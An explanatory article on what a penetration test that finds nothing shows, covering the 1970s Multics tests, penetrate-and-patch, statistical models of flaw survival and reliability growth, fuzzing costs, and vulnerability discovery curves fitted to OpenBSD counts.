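# Vulnerability discovery rates and what a penetration test that finds nothing shows

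## What a penetration test does and what it reports

A penetration test is an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to break into a computer system and find flaws that a real attacker could use. Governments, banks and software companies routinely commission these tests, and the testers report what they broke and how. A clean result, in which they break nothing, is hard to interpret because the system may be secure or the testers may have had too little time, skill or luck. Which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly testers find flaws as they keep searching, whether fixing flaws leaves few others to find, and how often one team finds flaws that another missed.

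A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of that evidence may be that skilled attackers tried and failed to break the system, as is often the case for AI models. The argument can then be no stronger than the inference from failed attacks to the absence of serious flaws.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its makers didn't intend. Most bugs don't affect security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break one of the system's security rules, so recognising one requires knowing those rules. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues make this point in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, a survey of 50 documented cases, and add that some vulnerabilities are planted deliberately rather than made by mistake. An exploit is a working method, usually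 a program, for using a vulnerability.

A test of Multics shows how much longer it can take to exploit a flaw than to find it. Multics was an operating system, conceived in 1965, that let many people share one large computer. Its most privileged programs did work for ordinary users, who gave them a pointer (a memory address) to where the results should go. A routine was supposed to check that the user was allowed to write at that address, but it had a gap. This bug was also a vulnerability, because a user could trick the privileged program into overwriting protected memory. Two US Air Force officers found it in February 1973. Karger and Schell described the test in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), which they later reprinted with a commentary, *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They estimated that it took one hour to identify the flaw, five to confirm it by some crude use, and twenty-four to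 write a convenient exploit.

Penetration testing is one of several ways to search for vulnerabilities, and the differences between the main ones matter a good deal when a search finds nothing.

| Kind of search | Who searches | With what access | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A hired or in-house team | Whatever the client grants, from a public address to user accounts and source code | Usually days or weeks, agreed in advance |
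| Fuzzing | A program that feeds the target very many generated inputs and watches for failures | A copy of the target that the fuzzer can run | Hours to years of machine time |
| Code audit | Reviewers who read the program, often with analysis tools | Source code | Days to months, depending on its size |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the owner's rules, for a payment per new flaw | Usually that of an ordinary user | Open-ended |
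| Red-teaming | People or programs acting as adversaries | Roughly what the imagined adversary would have | From hours to months |

Red-teaming a company can cover its staff and buildings as well as its software, while red-teaming an AI model means trying to elicit forbidden or dangerous behaviour. Each kind of search also has its own blind spots. A fuzzer typically detects crashes, so it can miss a program that leaks a secret without crashing. In the standard US government manual, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) distinguish testing from examination. Testing exercises a system and compares its behaviour with what was expected, while examination, such as a code audit, inspects the system. They advise organisations to combine techniques because none gives a full picture alone.

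### One test, from agreed scope to report

In their manual, Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The Multics test of 1972–73, decades earlier, followed much the same steps, and its published record is unusually frank.

During planning, the parties set the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards agency, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints established before a test begins. For the Multics test, the Air Force bought computer time at MIT and at the Phoenix plant of Honeywell, the manufacturer, under contracts that named security testing as the purpose. The testers agreed to do no real harm, and they kept their exploit listings and the decrypted passwords in a safe approved for Top Secret papers. They attacked from ordinary accounts, though at MIT any user could read the system's source code. They had a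 budget of less than half of one person's time and aimed to find only one vulnerability each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures.

For discovery and attack, most serious teams of the period used what Landwehr and colleagues call the flaw hypothesis methodology. The testers learn how the system works, guess where it might be weak, confirm or reject each guess from documents and trials, and then generalise from the confirmed flaws to guide the next guesses. Karger and Schell added a rehearsal. They debugged each attack on a second Multics machine at an Air Force laboratory before using it at MIT, where they tried to take or alter data without the staff noticing. (Typing errors crashed the MIT machine twice all the same.)

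For the hardware part of the work, the team wrote a program, the "subverter", that ran in the background and tried one of 22 forbidden or sensitive operations every minute, to see whether a failing component would allow it. Over a year it ran for 1,100 hours, made some 69,000 attempts and detected no security-relevant component failure. But while experimenting with the program, the testers noticed a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access check. This happened only if an instruction at certain positions in one block of memory pointed to a second instruction at the very start of another block, and the second instruction reached its target through a pointer in the first block. If the second instruction addressed its target in the more usual way, the check worked properly. Honeywell said informally that the error came from a modification made at MIT and then copied to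 every other site.

The exercise took an estimated 257 hours of labour and $1,560 of computer time. The testers identified three software vulnerabilities in about two hours in total. The report also lists the areas they did not test (input and output, process management and the administrative interfaces), which clients are not always told. The testers described their search of the software as neither exhaustive nor systematic.

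Suppose the same people had spent the same 257 hours and found nothing. "No vulnerabilities found" would have been true, but only for the portions of Multics that two part-time testers had looked at and the kinds of weakness they had thought to try. A reader at the Pentagon, which wanted to put secret and unclassified work on one Multics machine, could easily have taken it for a statement about Multics as a whole. The result would also have applied only to the system as it was when tested. Honeywell was already replacing that computer model, and on his first login to the new one, an analyst stumbled on a hardware flaw that crashed it. Modern guidance is fairly careful about these limits. A text on the aggregator site Cybertzar limits the assurance from a well-scoped test to good configuration and the absence of common or publicly known vulnerabilities, in the components tested, at the time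 of testing. That assurance doesn't cover unpublished flaws. It also doesn't include the number a reader would most like to have, the chance that this team would have found a serious flaw if there had been one, which a typical report omits.

### Why a success proves more than any number of failures

A system has a vulnerability if at least one sequence of actions breaks a security rule, so a single working attack proves that it has one. Proving that it has none would require showing that no sequence of actions breaks a rule in any state the system can reach. Each failed attack tests only one sequence in one state, so even a million failed attacks leave the rest untested.

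The best-known statement of this point is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), which says that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra made an exception in the same text for functions with finitely many inputs, where trying every input amounts to a proof. The exception is of little help with an operating system. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, estimated that trying every possible program on a substantial computer would take longer than the sun will last.

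The US military had reached the same view on its own, for practical reasons. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, the worry began in the 1960s with time-sharing, which put several users' programs and data into one computer's memory at once. A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware concluded in 1970 that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every condition. The armed forces were meanwhile sending in "tiger teams", authorised groups of attackers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of an expert panel, Anderson (1972) wrote that if a tiger team failed to break into a system, the system's security state would be "unknown". The case was hypothetical at the time, since the panel knew of no tiger team that had failed.

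"Unknown" is the right answer to whether the system can be certified, but it is too strong if it means that a failed attack by skilled attackers tells us nothing. Thirty years later, Karger and Schell wrote more precisely that the failure shows that this particular team found no vulnerabilities. How much that should change anyone's confidence is a question of probability.

### Penetrate and patch

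Engineers in the 1970s had tried having a team attack a system, repairing what it found, and sending in another team, with the system to be called secure once the teams stopped succeeding. They called this "penetrate and patch". *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), sent to colleagues at MIT and elsewhere that February, covered known holes that nobody had yet fixed on the MIT system.

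Schell gave several reasons why the procedure could not certify anything. New attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Repairs also went wrong, because most holes came from honest oversights in a hard design problem, and whoever wrote the patch faced the same problem. When Honeywell built a new Multics computer with every reported implementation flaw corrected, the tiger team broke into it through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Some holes had no practical repair; Landwehr and colleagues record cases in which the system depended on the flaw to work. The defender also has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one.

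Planted flaws are even harder to find. The Multics testers inserted a trap door, hidden code that gave them access when they entered a 72-bit password. It took up fewer than ten of about 100,000 instructions, and by Schell's account the manufacturer could not find it even when told that it existed and how it worked. Honeywell unknowingly shipped another trap door, which the testers had made harmless, to the Pentagon. An odd error message during an audit at General Motors revealed it roughly a year after a hint about it appeared in the published report.

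Schell's preferred remedy was the security kernel, a core of hardware and software through which every access to data must pass, small enough to prove correct. A proof covers all attacks at once, including those nobody has thought of, which testing cannot do. The case against penetrate and patch came largely from people promoting this alternative. Schell commissioned the Anderson panel, co-wrote the Multics report and wrote the 1979 article, so the three sources are not independent. The Multics test was also meant to persuade a reluctant Honeywell that its product needed work. But the break-ins were real, and the logical point does not depend on who makes it. Proof also has limits, because a proof about the kernel's software assumes that the hardware checks every access, and a field modification to the Multics machines had made that assumption false. Landwehr and colleagues accordingly held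 that better ways of building systems do not remove the need to test them. Penetrate and patch can also serve the more modest aim of improving a system, and not everyone who did this work expected it to certify one. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, in which Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues describe breaking into a university time-sharing system, recommended penetration testing as a cost-effective way to improve an operating system until something better came along.

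### How long a single flaw survives

If testing cannot prove absence, one can still ask how likely a given flaw is to escape a given amount of testing. The simplest model treats testing as random search. Each flaw has its own rate of being hit, written $\lambda$: the expected number of hits per hour of testing. Divide $t$ hours into $n$ short trials. In each trial the chance of hitting the flaw is about $\lambda t/n$, so the chance of missing it every time is $(1-\lambda t/n)^n$, and as the trials get shorter this approaches

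$$P(\text{flaw survives } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A flaw's chance of surviving a test falls exponentially with testing time, and it falls faster the more often testers hit the flaw. A flaw that testers hit on average once in 100 hours has a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours of testing and a 5% chance of surviving 300. A flaw that they hit once in 10,000 hours has a 97% chance of surviving 300 hours. A clean result after 300 hours is therefore fairly strong evidence against the first flaw and almost none against the second, though the second may do just as much damage once somebody finds it.

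Rates this far apart are realistic. Karger and Schell estimated that identifying the hardware flaw took 60 hours and that identifying two of the software flaws took half an hour each. These are rough estimates of single events, so they don't establish a rate, but they differ by a factor of 120 within one small project. The trap door is a more extreme case. Someone guessing its 72-bit password at random, a million times a second, would need about 150 million years on average, while the people who planted it needed one try. The rate therefore depends on who is searching and how, as well as on the flaw. The model also assumes that the rate stays constant and that each trial is independent of the last, which idealizes how human testers work.

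## Why flaws get harder to find as testing goes on

A real system has many flaws, and testers hit some of them far more often than others. They tend to find the easy ones first. Once the owners have fixed those, the remaining flaws are harder to hit on average, so the next one takes longer to find.

Each flaw's chance of surviving falls exponentially with testing time, but in practice the failure rate of the whole system (the rate at which tests still hit a flaw) falls much more slowly. In a 1984 study of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, Adams found that the chance of the next test failing was roughly proportional to one over the number of tests already run, so ten times the testing gave about ten times the reliability.

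### How many fast declines add up to a slow one

A physicist, a security engineer and the head of a software company worked out why. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, start with a system that has $N_0$ flaws, where flaw $i$ has its own hit rate $\lambda_i$, and they suppose that testers fix each flaw as soon as they hit it. After $t$ hours, flaw $i$ is still present with probability $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, and if it is present it adds $\lambda_i$ to the failure rate. The expected failure rate is therefore

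$$E(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

Whatever the individual rates are, the expected failure rate $E(t)$ after $t$ hours of testing is at most $N_0/t$, where $N_0$ is the number of flaws at the start. Each failure removes one flaw, so the failure rate only goes down. The testers therefore remove at least $t \times E(t)$ flaws on average during the first $t$ hours, and they can't remove more than $N_0$.

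Whether the failure rate falls faster than this depends on how the hit rates vary. If all the flaws had the same hit rate, the failure rate would eventually fall exponentially. In a large system the hit rates differ by many orders of magnitude, and at time $t$ most failures come from flaws with hit rates near $1/t$, because testers have already removed most of the flaws that are easier to hit and seldom hit the harder ones. As testing continues, $1/t$ falls, and if there are always more flaws with hit rates near it, the failure rate stays close to $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant smaller than $N_0$.

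For this to hold exactly, the number of flaws with rates between $\lambda$ and $\lambda + d\lambda$ has to be $(k/\lambda)\,d\lambda$. Putting that into the sum gives

$$E(t) = \int \lambda \cdot \frac{k}{\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = k\int e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda \approx \frac{k}{t}.$$

A spread of this kind has the same number of flaws, about $2.3k$, in every tenfold range of hit rates. If $k = 10$, testers find about 23 flaws between hour 10 and hour 100, another 23 by hour 1,000, and another 23 by hour 10,000. At hour 1,000 the system still fails once every 100 hours, and at hour 10,000 once every 1,000 hours.

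Brady and colleagues find evidence for this spread in Adams's tables, which cover many commercial products and several orders of magnitude in hit rate. They had to reinterpret the tables, because they think Adams misdescribed which quantity the tables gave. Even on their reading, the number of flaws follows $1/\lambda$ only at the lower rates. At higher rates it is closer to $1/\lambda^{1.5}$, which would make the failure rate fall more slowly still at first, as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The limit $N_0/t$ can be proved from the assumptions. The tendency of real systems to stay near $k/t$ for a long time is better described as an observed regularity with a plausible explanation, although Brady and colleagues call their explanation rigorous. Adams concluded from the same data that most of the benefit of fixing bugs before users run into them came from a fairly small number of high-rate bugs, found early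 in a product's life.

Brady and colleagues also derive what they call a version of Murphy's law, in which testing removes only as many flaws as it must for the system to pass the tests. In their mathematics, the surviving flaws minimise a quantity analogous to free energy in physics. The result arises because testers who fix only what fails leave every other flaw in place. An owner who could somehow remove only the most easily hit flaws could reach the same failure rate by removing even fewer. The remaining flaws do little harm while people use the system much as the testers did. They start to matter when the use changes, and an attacker deliberately uses a system in ways its makers didn't expect.

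### The worst case for a given number of flaws

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the London safety consultancy Adelard, had meanwhile reached a similar result with a shorter argument. Their 1996 paper, *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, sets an upper limit on the failure rate using only an estimate of how many flaws there were at the start, with no assumption about the spread of hit rates.

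After $t$ hours, one flaw contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the expected failure rate. This is small when $\lambda$ is large, because testers have almost certainly found the flaw, and also when $\lambda$ is small, because the flaw hardly ever causes a failure. Somewhere in between it has a maximum. Setting the derivative $(1 - \lambda t)e^{-\lambda t}$ to zero puts the maximum at $\lambda = 1/t$, where the contribution is $1/(et)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. So $N$ flaws together contribute at most

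$$E(t) \le \frac{N}{et}.$$

For a test of 10,000 hours, the contribution of a single flaw looks like this:

| Average time to hit the flaw | Chance that it survives the test | Expected failures from it per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

Suppose the system started with 100 flaws. In the worst case, all of them are of the 10,000-hour kind, and the failure rate after the test is $100/(e \times 10{,}000)$, or one failure every 272 hours. Five full-time testers work about 10,000 hours in a year, but that much testing guarantees only that one more person searching in the same way would need at least about seven weeks, on average, to break in. To guarantee a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours, the testers would have to work for about 368,000 hours.

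Real systems should do better, because their flaws are not all of the worst possible kind. If the 100 flaws have hit rates spread evenly, in the sense above, from once in 10 hours to once in 10 million hours, then $k$ is about 7 and the mean time to failure after the same test is about 1,400 hours. This is five times better than the guarantee but still much shorter than the test. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, also get a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the hit rates follow a bell curve. They argue that this distribution arises naturally from the structure of programs. In 1996 they reported that the original bound appeared to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental data. This supports the bound as a limit more than as a prediction, because an upper bound can agree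 with data and still be far from the true value.

The bound depends on $N$, which nobody knows for certain (one way to estimate it is to fit curves to counts of reported vulnerabilities). *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) sets out the bound's four other assumptions: removing one flaw doesn't change the hit rates of the others, the rates stay constant over time, no two flaws cause the same failure, and the testers notice every failure and fix its cause at once. The paper relaxes the last assumption by supposing that a flaw causes $d$ failures before anyone fixes it, which raises the bound to $Nd/(et)$. Adams reported that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. With $d = 8$, the guarantee in the example drops from 272 hours to 34.

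Small systems avoid much of this problem. Bishop and Bloomfield also calculate the worst-case chance that a program will run without failure for another period as long as the original test. That chance is 24% if the program started with five flaws and 75% if it started with one. If there is only a 10% chance that the program ever had a flaw (and at most one), the figure is 97.5%, and the chance of no failure never drops below 90%, however long the program runs. These figures support the case for Schell's security kernel, which might be small enough to have no flaws.

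### A small attacker against a large defender

Defenders usually have far more testing time than any one attacker. Ross Anderson, the security engineer who worked with Brady and Ball (not the Anderson of the 1972 panel), argued that this doesn't protect them. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagines that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to find the bugs before Paddy does, has source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

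With a million bugs, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian, with ten million hours in the same year, finds about 10,000, and his chance of having found Paddy's bug is $1 - e^{-0.01}$, or about 1%. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 and 10%, which would be right if Brian had 100 million hours. The correction strengthens Anderson's point, because Brian would need about 230 years to have a 90% chance of finding Paddy's bug.

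Anderson considered three possibilities that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or a grey market for swapping bugs, but he would still need far less effort than Brian. Second, a single repair, such as a new compiler that prevents one common type of error, might remove a large share of the bugs at once. Third, the security-critical part of the system could be small enough for Brian to find all its bugs. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon because it would make work harder for application developers, whom the platform vendors want to attract.

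The example depends heavily on its choice of numbers, though. It gives every bug the same very low hit rate, and that suits Paddy. Suppose instead that the rates follow the $k/\lambda$ spread, and that an attacker tests for $a$ hours and a defender for $b$ hours, independently. The attacker finds a given flaw, and the defender misses it, with probability $(1 - e^{-\lambda a})e^{-\lambda b}$. Adding this up over all the flaws gives the expected number that only the attacker knows:

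$$k \ln\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right).$$

Paddy has one ten-thousandth of Brian's hours, so this is roughly $k/10{,}000$. If a million bugs have rates spread evenly from once an hour to once in 10 billion hours, $k$ is about 43,000 and Paddy still ends the year with about four bugs that Brian doesn't have. With a thousand bugs spread over the same range, $k$ is about 43 and Paddy can expect 0.004 such bugs, so he will almost certainly have none. A weak attacker can therefore count on beating a strong defender only if the supply of rare flaws is large compared with the defender's advantage in effort. Only measurement can show how large that supply is and how often real searchers find the same flaws.

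### Does publishing the source code help the attacker or the defender?

*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) applies the same theory to the old dispute over whether publishing a program's code makes it safer. Advocates of open source say it does, because more people can find and fix the flaws, while their opponents reply that attackers can read the code as well. The paper claims that under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

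Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw $c$ times harder to hit. If the defenders had already tested with the code open and only the attackers had to work without it, the failure rate that the attackers face would fall from $k/t$ to $k/(ct)$. But if the defenders also did all their testing without the code, they have done only $1/c$ as much effective testing, so each flaw has survived with probability $e^{-\lambda_i t/c}$. The failure rate is then

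$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{c}\, e^{-\lambda_i t/c} \approx \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{k}{t/c} = \frac{k}{t},$$

exactly what it was before. The defenders have removed fewer flaws, but the attackers have more trouble with the ones that remain. Companies often test first with the code and then release a trial version to outsiders who don't have it. Anderson argues that this makes little difference in the end, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do more effective testing than a few dozen insiders, even if they find flaws 100 times harder to hit.

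The cancellation depends on the $k/t$ law. If all the flaws had the same hit rate, secrecy would help the defenders early in testing and openness would help them later. Anderson's follow-up, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the other conditions. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent of each other, testers must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it is found. Anderson compares the result to theorems in auction theory which show that different auction rules raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold mobile phone licences under slightly different rules raised very different sums. Such a theorem is useful because it shows which conditions made the difference.

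Anderson himself lists many reasons why the conditions fail. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, attackers can check open code for it quickly, but they have to build test cases first if the code is closed. Users are slow to install repairs, and at the time most network attacks used vulnerabilities for which a repair already existed. The initial quality of the code, and therefore $k$, may also differ. Windows and the open-source system GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If users were all equally good testers and $k$ were the same, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, but it wasn't. Anderson takes this as a sign that GNU/Linux had better code initially, or users who reported problems more effectively. The comparison is rough because the number of reported vulnerabilities depends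 on how hard people look and what they choose to report.

Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) reach a different answer from Anderson's in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*. They model the search as a race between a group of attackers, who win if any of them finds any exploitable error, and a group of defenders, who have to find every error to win. Adding defenders brings diminishing returns, since $d$ defenders who each have a chance $p$ of finding an error find it together with probability $1 - (1-p)^d$, which is less than $dp$. Härtig and colleagues conclude that the defenders' chance of winning cannot exceed a fixed limit, however many defenders there are. They assume that errors are spread uniformly through the code, which they call a bold assumption. Anderson compares failure rates, while Härtig and colleagues compare chances of a complete win, so their results don't contradict each other.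 An owner who can tolerate an occasional break-in will care more about Anderson's result, and one who cannot tolerate any will care more about Härtig and colleagues'.

### What the next find costs in fuzzing

Fuzzing is closer to random testing than any human search, so it's a natural place to look for the same pattern. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two widely used fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. The largest set had 263 programs and 58 million lines of code, and each program had four six-hour runs. A second set had 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, and each program had twenty runs.

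"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" examines how many more vulnerabilities a fuzzer finds in a fixed time when it runs on more machines. Each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines, so every new find might require twice as many. A straight line relating vulnerabilities found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Adding machines was much more effective for finding the same vulnerabilities faster. With 512 machines, it took less than a minute to find what one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

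Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by dividing the times in the records of single runs, so that a find after eight minutes on one machine counted as a find after one minute on eight. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic. For the largest set, the fit covers only the range from one machine to eight, where other slowly rising curves might fit nearly as well. In a third set of six programs, which they tested with AFL, three did worse than the line predicted, and the number of new test inputs that AFL kept did not grow steadily even when they repeatedly doubled the number of machines. For one program, a library for reading XML files, code coverage suddenly rose after a slow stretch. When they extended those runs to 90 days, they saw two separate phases of steady growth. A long slow period can end when the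 fuzzer reaches a new part of the program.

To explain the pattern, Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 flaws whose logarithms of hit probability were spread evenly over a wide range. Brady and colleagues' theory uses the same spread, and in it the number of flaws found also grows as the logarithm of the effort. The simulation reproduces the straight line, but it assumes the spread that needs explaining, and Böhme and Falk don't offer it as a proof. The measurements are better evidence that many programs have flaws spread this way.

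Böhme and Falk's results seem to favour the defender, whereas Anderson's example favoured the attacker. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new, then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer would find at most five more. In this example, $k$ in the formula above is about 1.1, and an attacker with one ten-thousandth of Google's effort would have almost no chance of finding anything. In Anderson's example, Windows had so many bugs that the same disadvantage hardly mattered.

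The attacker can also use a different fuzzer. Several practitioners told Böhme and Falk, in response to their findings, that a better way of generating inputs can reduce the effort of finding a given bug by orders of magnitude. A new method can easily find flaws that the old one almost never hit. If a defender's fuzzer has found nothing for months, that is good evidence about what the same fuzzer would find next month, but much weaker evidence about what other methods would find.

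### What random testing leaves out

The theory treats a test as a series of independent draws from the ways people might use a system. But testers concentrate on the parts they know or find interesting. Brady and colleagues allow for this by treating a team that covers $1/K$ of a uniform program as having tested that part $K$ times as thoroughly, and the rest not at all. In their experience of software development, a team soon stops finding much, and a second tester then finds several important bugs quite quickly. They therefore advise companies to have different testers work in parallel.

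The order of inputs may also matter. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* gives evidence that the inputs that trigger a flaw often lie next to each other. In a control system, where each input resembles the last, the inputs may stay far from the ones that trigger a flaw for a long time before reaching them. If the inputs drift at random, the chance of a failure falls as the time since the last failure grows, even though nobody has fixed anything. A tester who sees no failures for a long time could easily mistake this for an improvement in the software.

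How hard people search also changes, sometimes abruptly. Anderson observes that a vendor's hired evaluators often find far less than hostile outsiders, such as competitors or ambitious research students, find after the product's release. In the early 1990s, Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.

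Finally, people learn from what they find, so one discovery can make many other flaws easier to find. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon followed, and according to Anderson they left the technology largely ineffective. Someone applying the $k/t$ law to the record of the previous 20 years would not have expected this run of attacks.

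## Fitting curves to counts of reported vulnerabilities

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound requires an estimate of how many flaws a system had at the start. One way to attempt this is to extrapolate from vulnerability reports, which are public for most widely used products. If a program had 40 reports in its first year, 20 in its second and 10 in its third, and we assume the yearly count will keep halving, we would estimate that about 10 flaws are left (5 + 2.5 + ...).

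A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for $y(t)$, the number of vulnerabilities found by time $t$, with two or three unknown constants. An analyst takes the dates of all reports for a product, usually from a public list such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), computes the running total for each month, and chooses the constants that bring the curve closest to those totals. Extending the curve gives a forecast. If the curve levels off, its final height is an estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities, and subtracting the known ones gives an estimate of the number left.

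### The main formulas

| Model | Vulnerabilities found by time $t$ | Assumption | Finite total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $At + B$ | People find vulnerabilities at a constant rate | No |
| Exponential (Goel–Okumoto) | $N(1 - e^{-\lambda t})$ | All vulnerabilities are equally easy to hit, and effort is constant | Yes, $N$ |
| Anderson's logarithmic | $k \ln t + C$ | The rate falls as $k/t$, with $t$ counted from release | No |
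| Logarithmic Poisson (Musa–Okumoto) | $\beta_0 \ln(1 + \beta_1 t)$ | The rate falls in the same way, counted from some time before release | No |
| Logistic (Alhazmi–Malaiya) | $B/(1 + BCe^{-ABt})$ | Attention grows at first, and then the supply runs down | Yes, $B$ |
| Weibull | $\gamma(1 - e^{-(t/\beta)^\alpha})$ | The rate may rise and then fall, not necessarily symmetrically | Yes, $\gamma$ |

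The exponential model applies the survival formula for a single flaw to $N$ flaws with the same hit rate. Anderson's model integrates the $k/t$ law over time, but it breaks down at release, when $t = 0$ and the law gives an infinite rate. The logarithmic Poisson model avoids this because its discovery rate is $\beta_0/(t + 1/\beta_1)$. This is the $k/t$ law with time measured from $1/\beta_1$ before release, which makes sense for software that its makers tested before release. The Weibull model becomes the exponential one when $\alpha = 1$ and gives an S-shaped curve when $\alpha$ is larger. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used the exponential model and one whose discovery rate changes by the same amount each month, so that the total follows a quadratic, $At^2/2 + Bt$.

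By choosing a model, an analyst assumes either that the total count of reported vulnerabilities will level off (exponential, logistic or Weibull) or that it will keep rising (linear or logarithmic). The analyst then estimates the model's constants from the data, which can at most also show that the model was a bad choice.

### The logistic model step by step

Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, start from the observation that an operating system attracts more and more attention after its release, until a newer competitor draws people away. They suppose that

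$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ay(B - y).$$

Here $B$ is the number of vulnerabilities that people will ever find, so $B - y$ is the number left to find, and the rate falls as these run out. The factor $y$ stands for the attention the system gets. This is more convenient than realistic, because attention depends on how many people use the system and how many of them are looking for vulnerabilities, rather than on how many have already been found.

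To solve the equation, put everything that contains $y$ on one side and split the fraction:

$$\frac{dy}{y(B-y)} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{B-y}\right)dy = A\,dt.$$

Integrating gives $\ln\frac{y}{B-y} = ABt - \ln(BC)$, where the constant $C$ depends on the starting point, and solving for $y$ gives

$$y(t) = \frac{B}{1 + BCe^{-ABt}}.$$

The curve has three phases. During the learning phase, few people know the system well, and discoveries are rare. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) provides some independent support for this, reporting that the time from a product's release to its first vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar people are with the system. In the linear phase, the rate stays near its peak of $AB^2/4$, which occurs when half of the total have been found. This phase lasts $2.63/(AB)$, while the count climbs from 21% to 79% of $B$. In the saturation phase,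 the rate falls as interest declines and fewer vulnerabilities remain.

This example of curve fitting uses a small set of real counts from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers audit their code for security. In *Software Security Growth Modeling* (2005), Ozment traced each vulnerability through the history of the source code and kept only those already present in version 2.2, released in December 1997, so that new code could not inflate the count.

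Dividing the logistic equation by $y$ gives $\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = A(B - y)$. If the model is right, each year's finds divided by that year's average running total should fall in a straight line as the running total grows, and should reach zero at $B$. (The year 1998 is no use for this, because its running total starts from zero.)

| Period | Found | Running total | Found ÷ average running total | Logistic curve |
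|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 19 | 19 | – | 19.5 |
| 1999 | 17 | 36 | 0.62 | 36.0 |
| 2000 | 17 | 53 | 0.38 | 53.3 |
| 2001 | 13 | 66 | 0.22 | 65.4 |
| January–May 2002 | 2 | 68 | – | 68.6 |

The least-squares line through the three ratios is about $0.955 - 0.0125y$, so $A$ is 0.0125 and $B$ is $0.955/0.0125$, or about 76. Making the curve pass through 36 at the end of 1999 gives $C \approx 0.099$. The curve stays within one vulnerability of every total, including the one for May 2002, which the fit didn't use. In this model, the linear phase ran from autumn 1998 to the middle of 2001, the rate peaked at about 18 a year, and only 10 vulnerabilities were left to find at the end of 2001. The curve is visibly off only at the beginning, because a logistic curve never reaches zero, and this one gives nine vulnerabilities on the first day of 1998, when the true count was zero.

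### Other curves through the same points

After such a close fit it is easy to believe in the 76. But three other models, fitted by least squares to the same four year-end totals, do nearly as well:

| Model | Largest miss, 1998–2001 | Forecast finds, January–May 2002 | Running total at the end of 2007 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.6 | 3.2 | 76 | 76 |
| Exponential | 0.8 | 5.5 | 127 | 201 |
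| Logarithmic Poisson | 0.9 | 5.6 | 134 | No limit |
| Linear | 1.6 | 6.6 | 162 | No limit |

Under the logistic model, 10 vulnerabilities remained to be found at the end of 2001. Under the exponential model, 135 remained, and the other two models set no limit on the number. Only two were found in early 2002, which favours the logistic model. However, a search that finds 5.5 vulnerabilities on average will find two or fewer about 9% of the time, and a few months with few finds may only mean that people were busy with something else.

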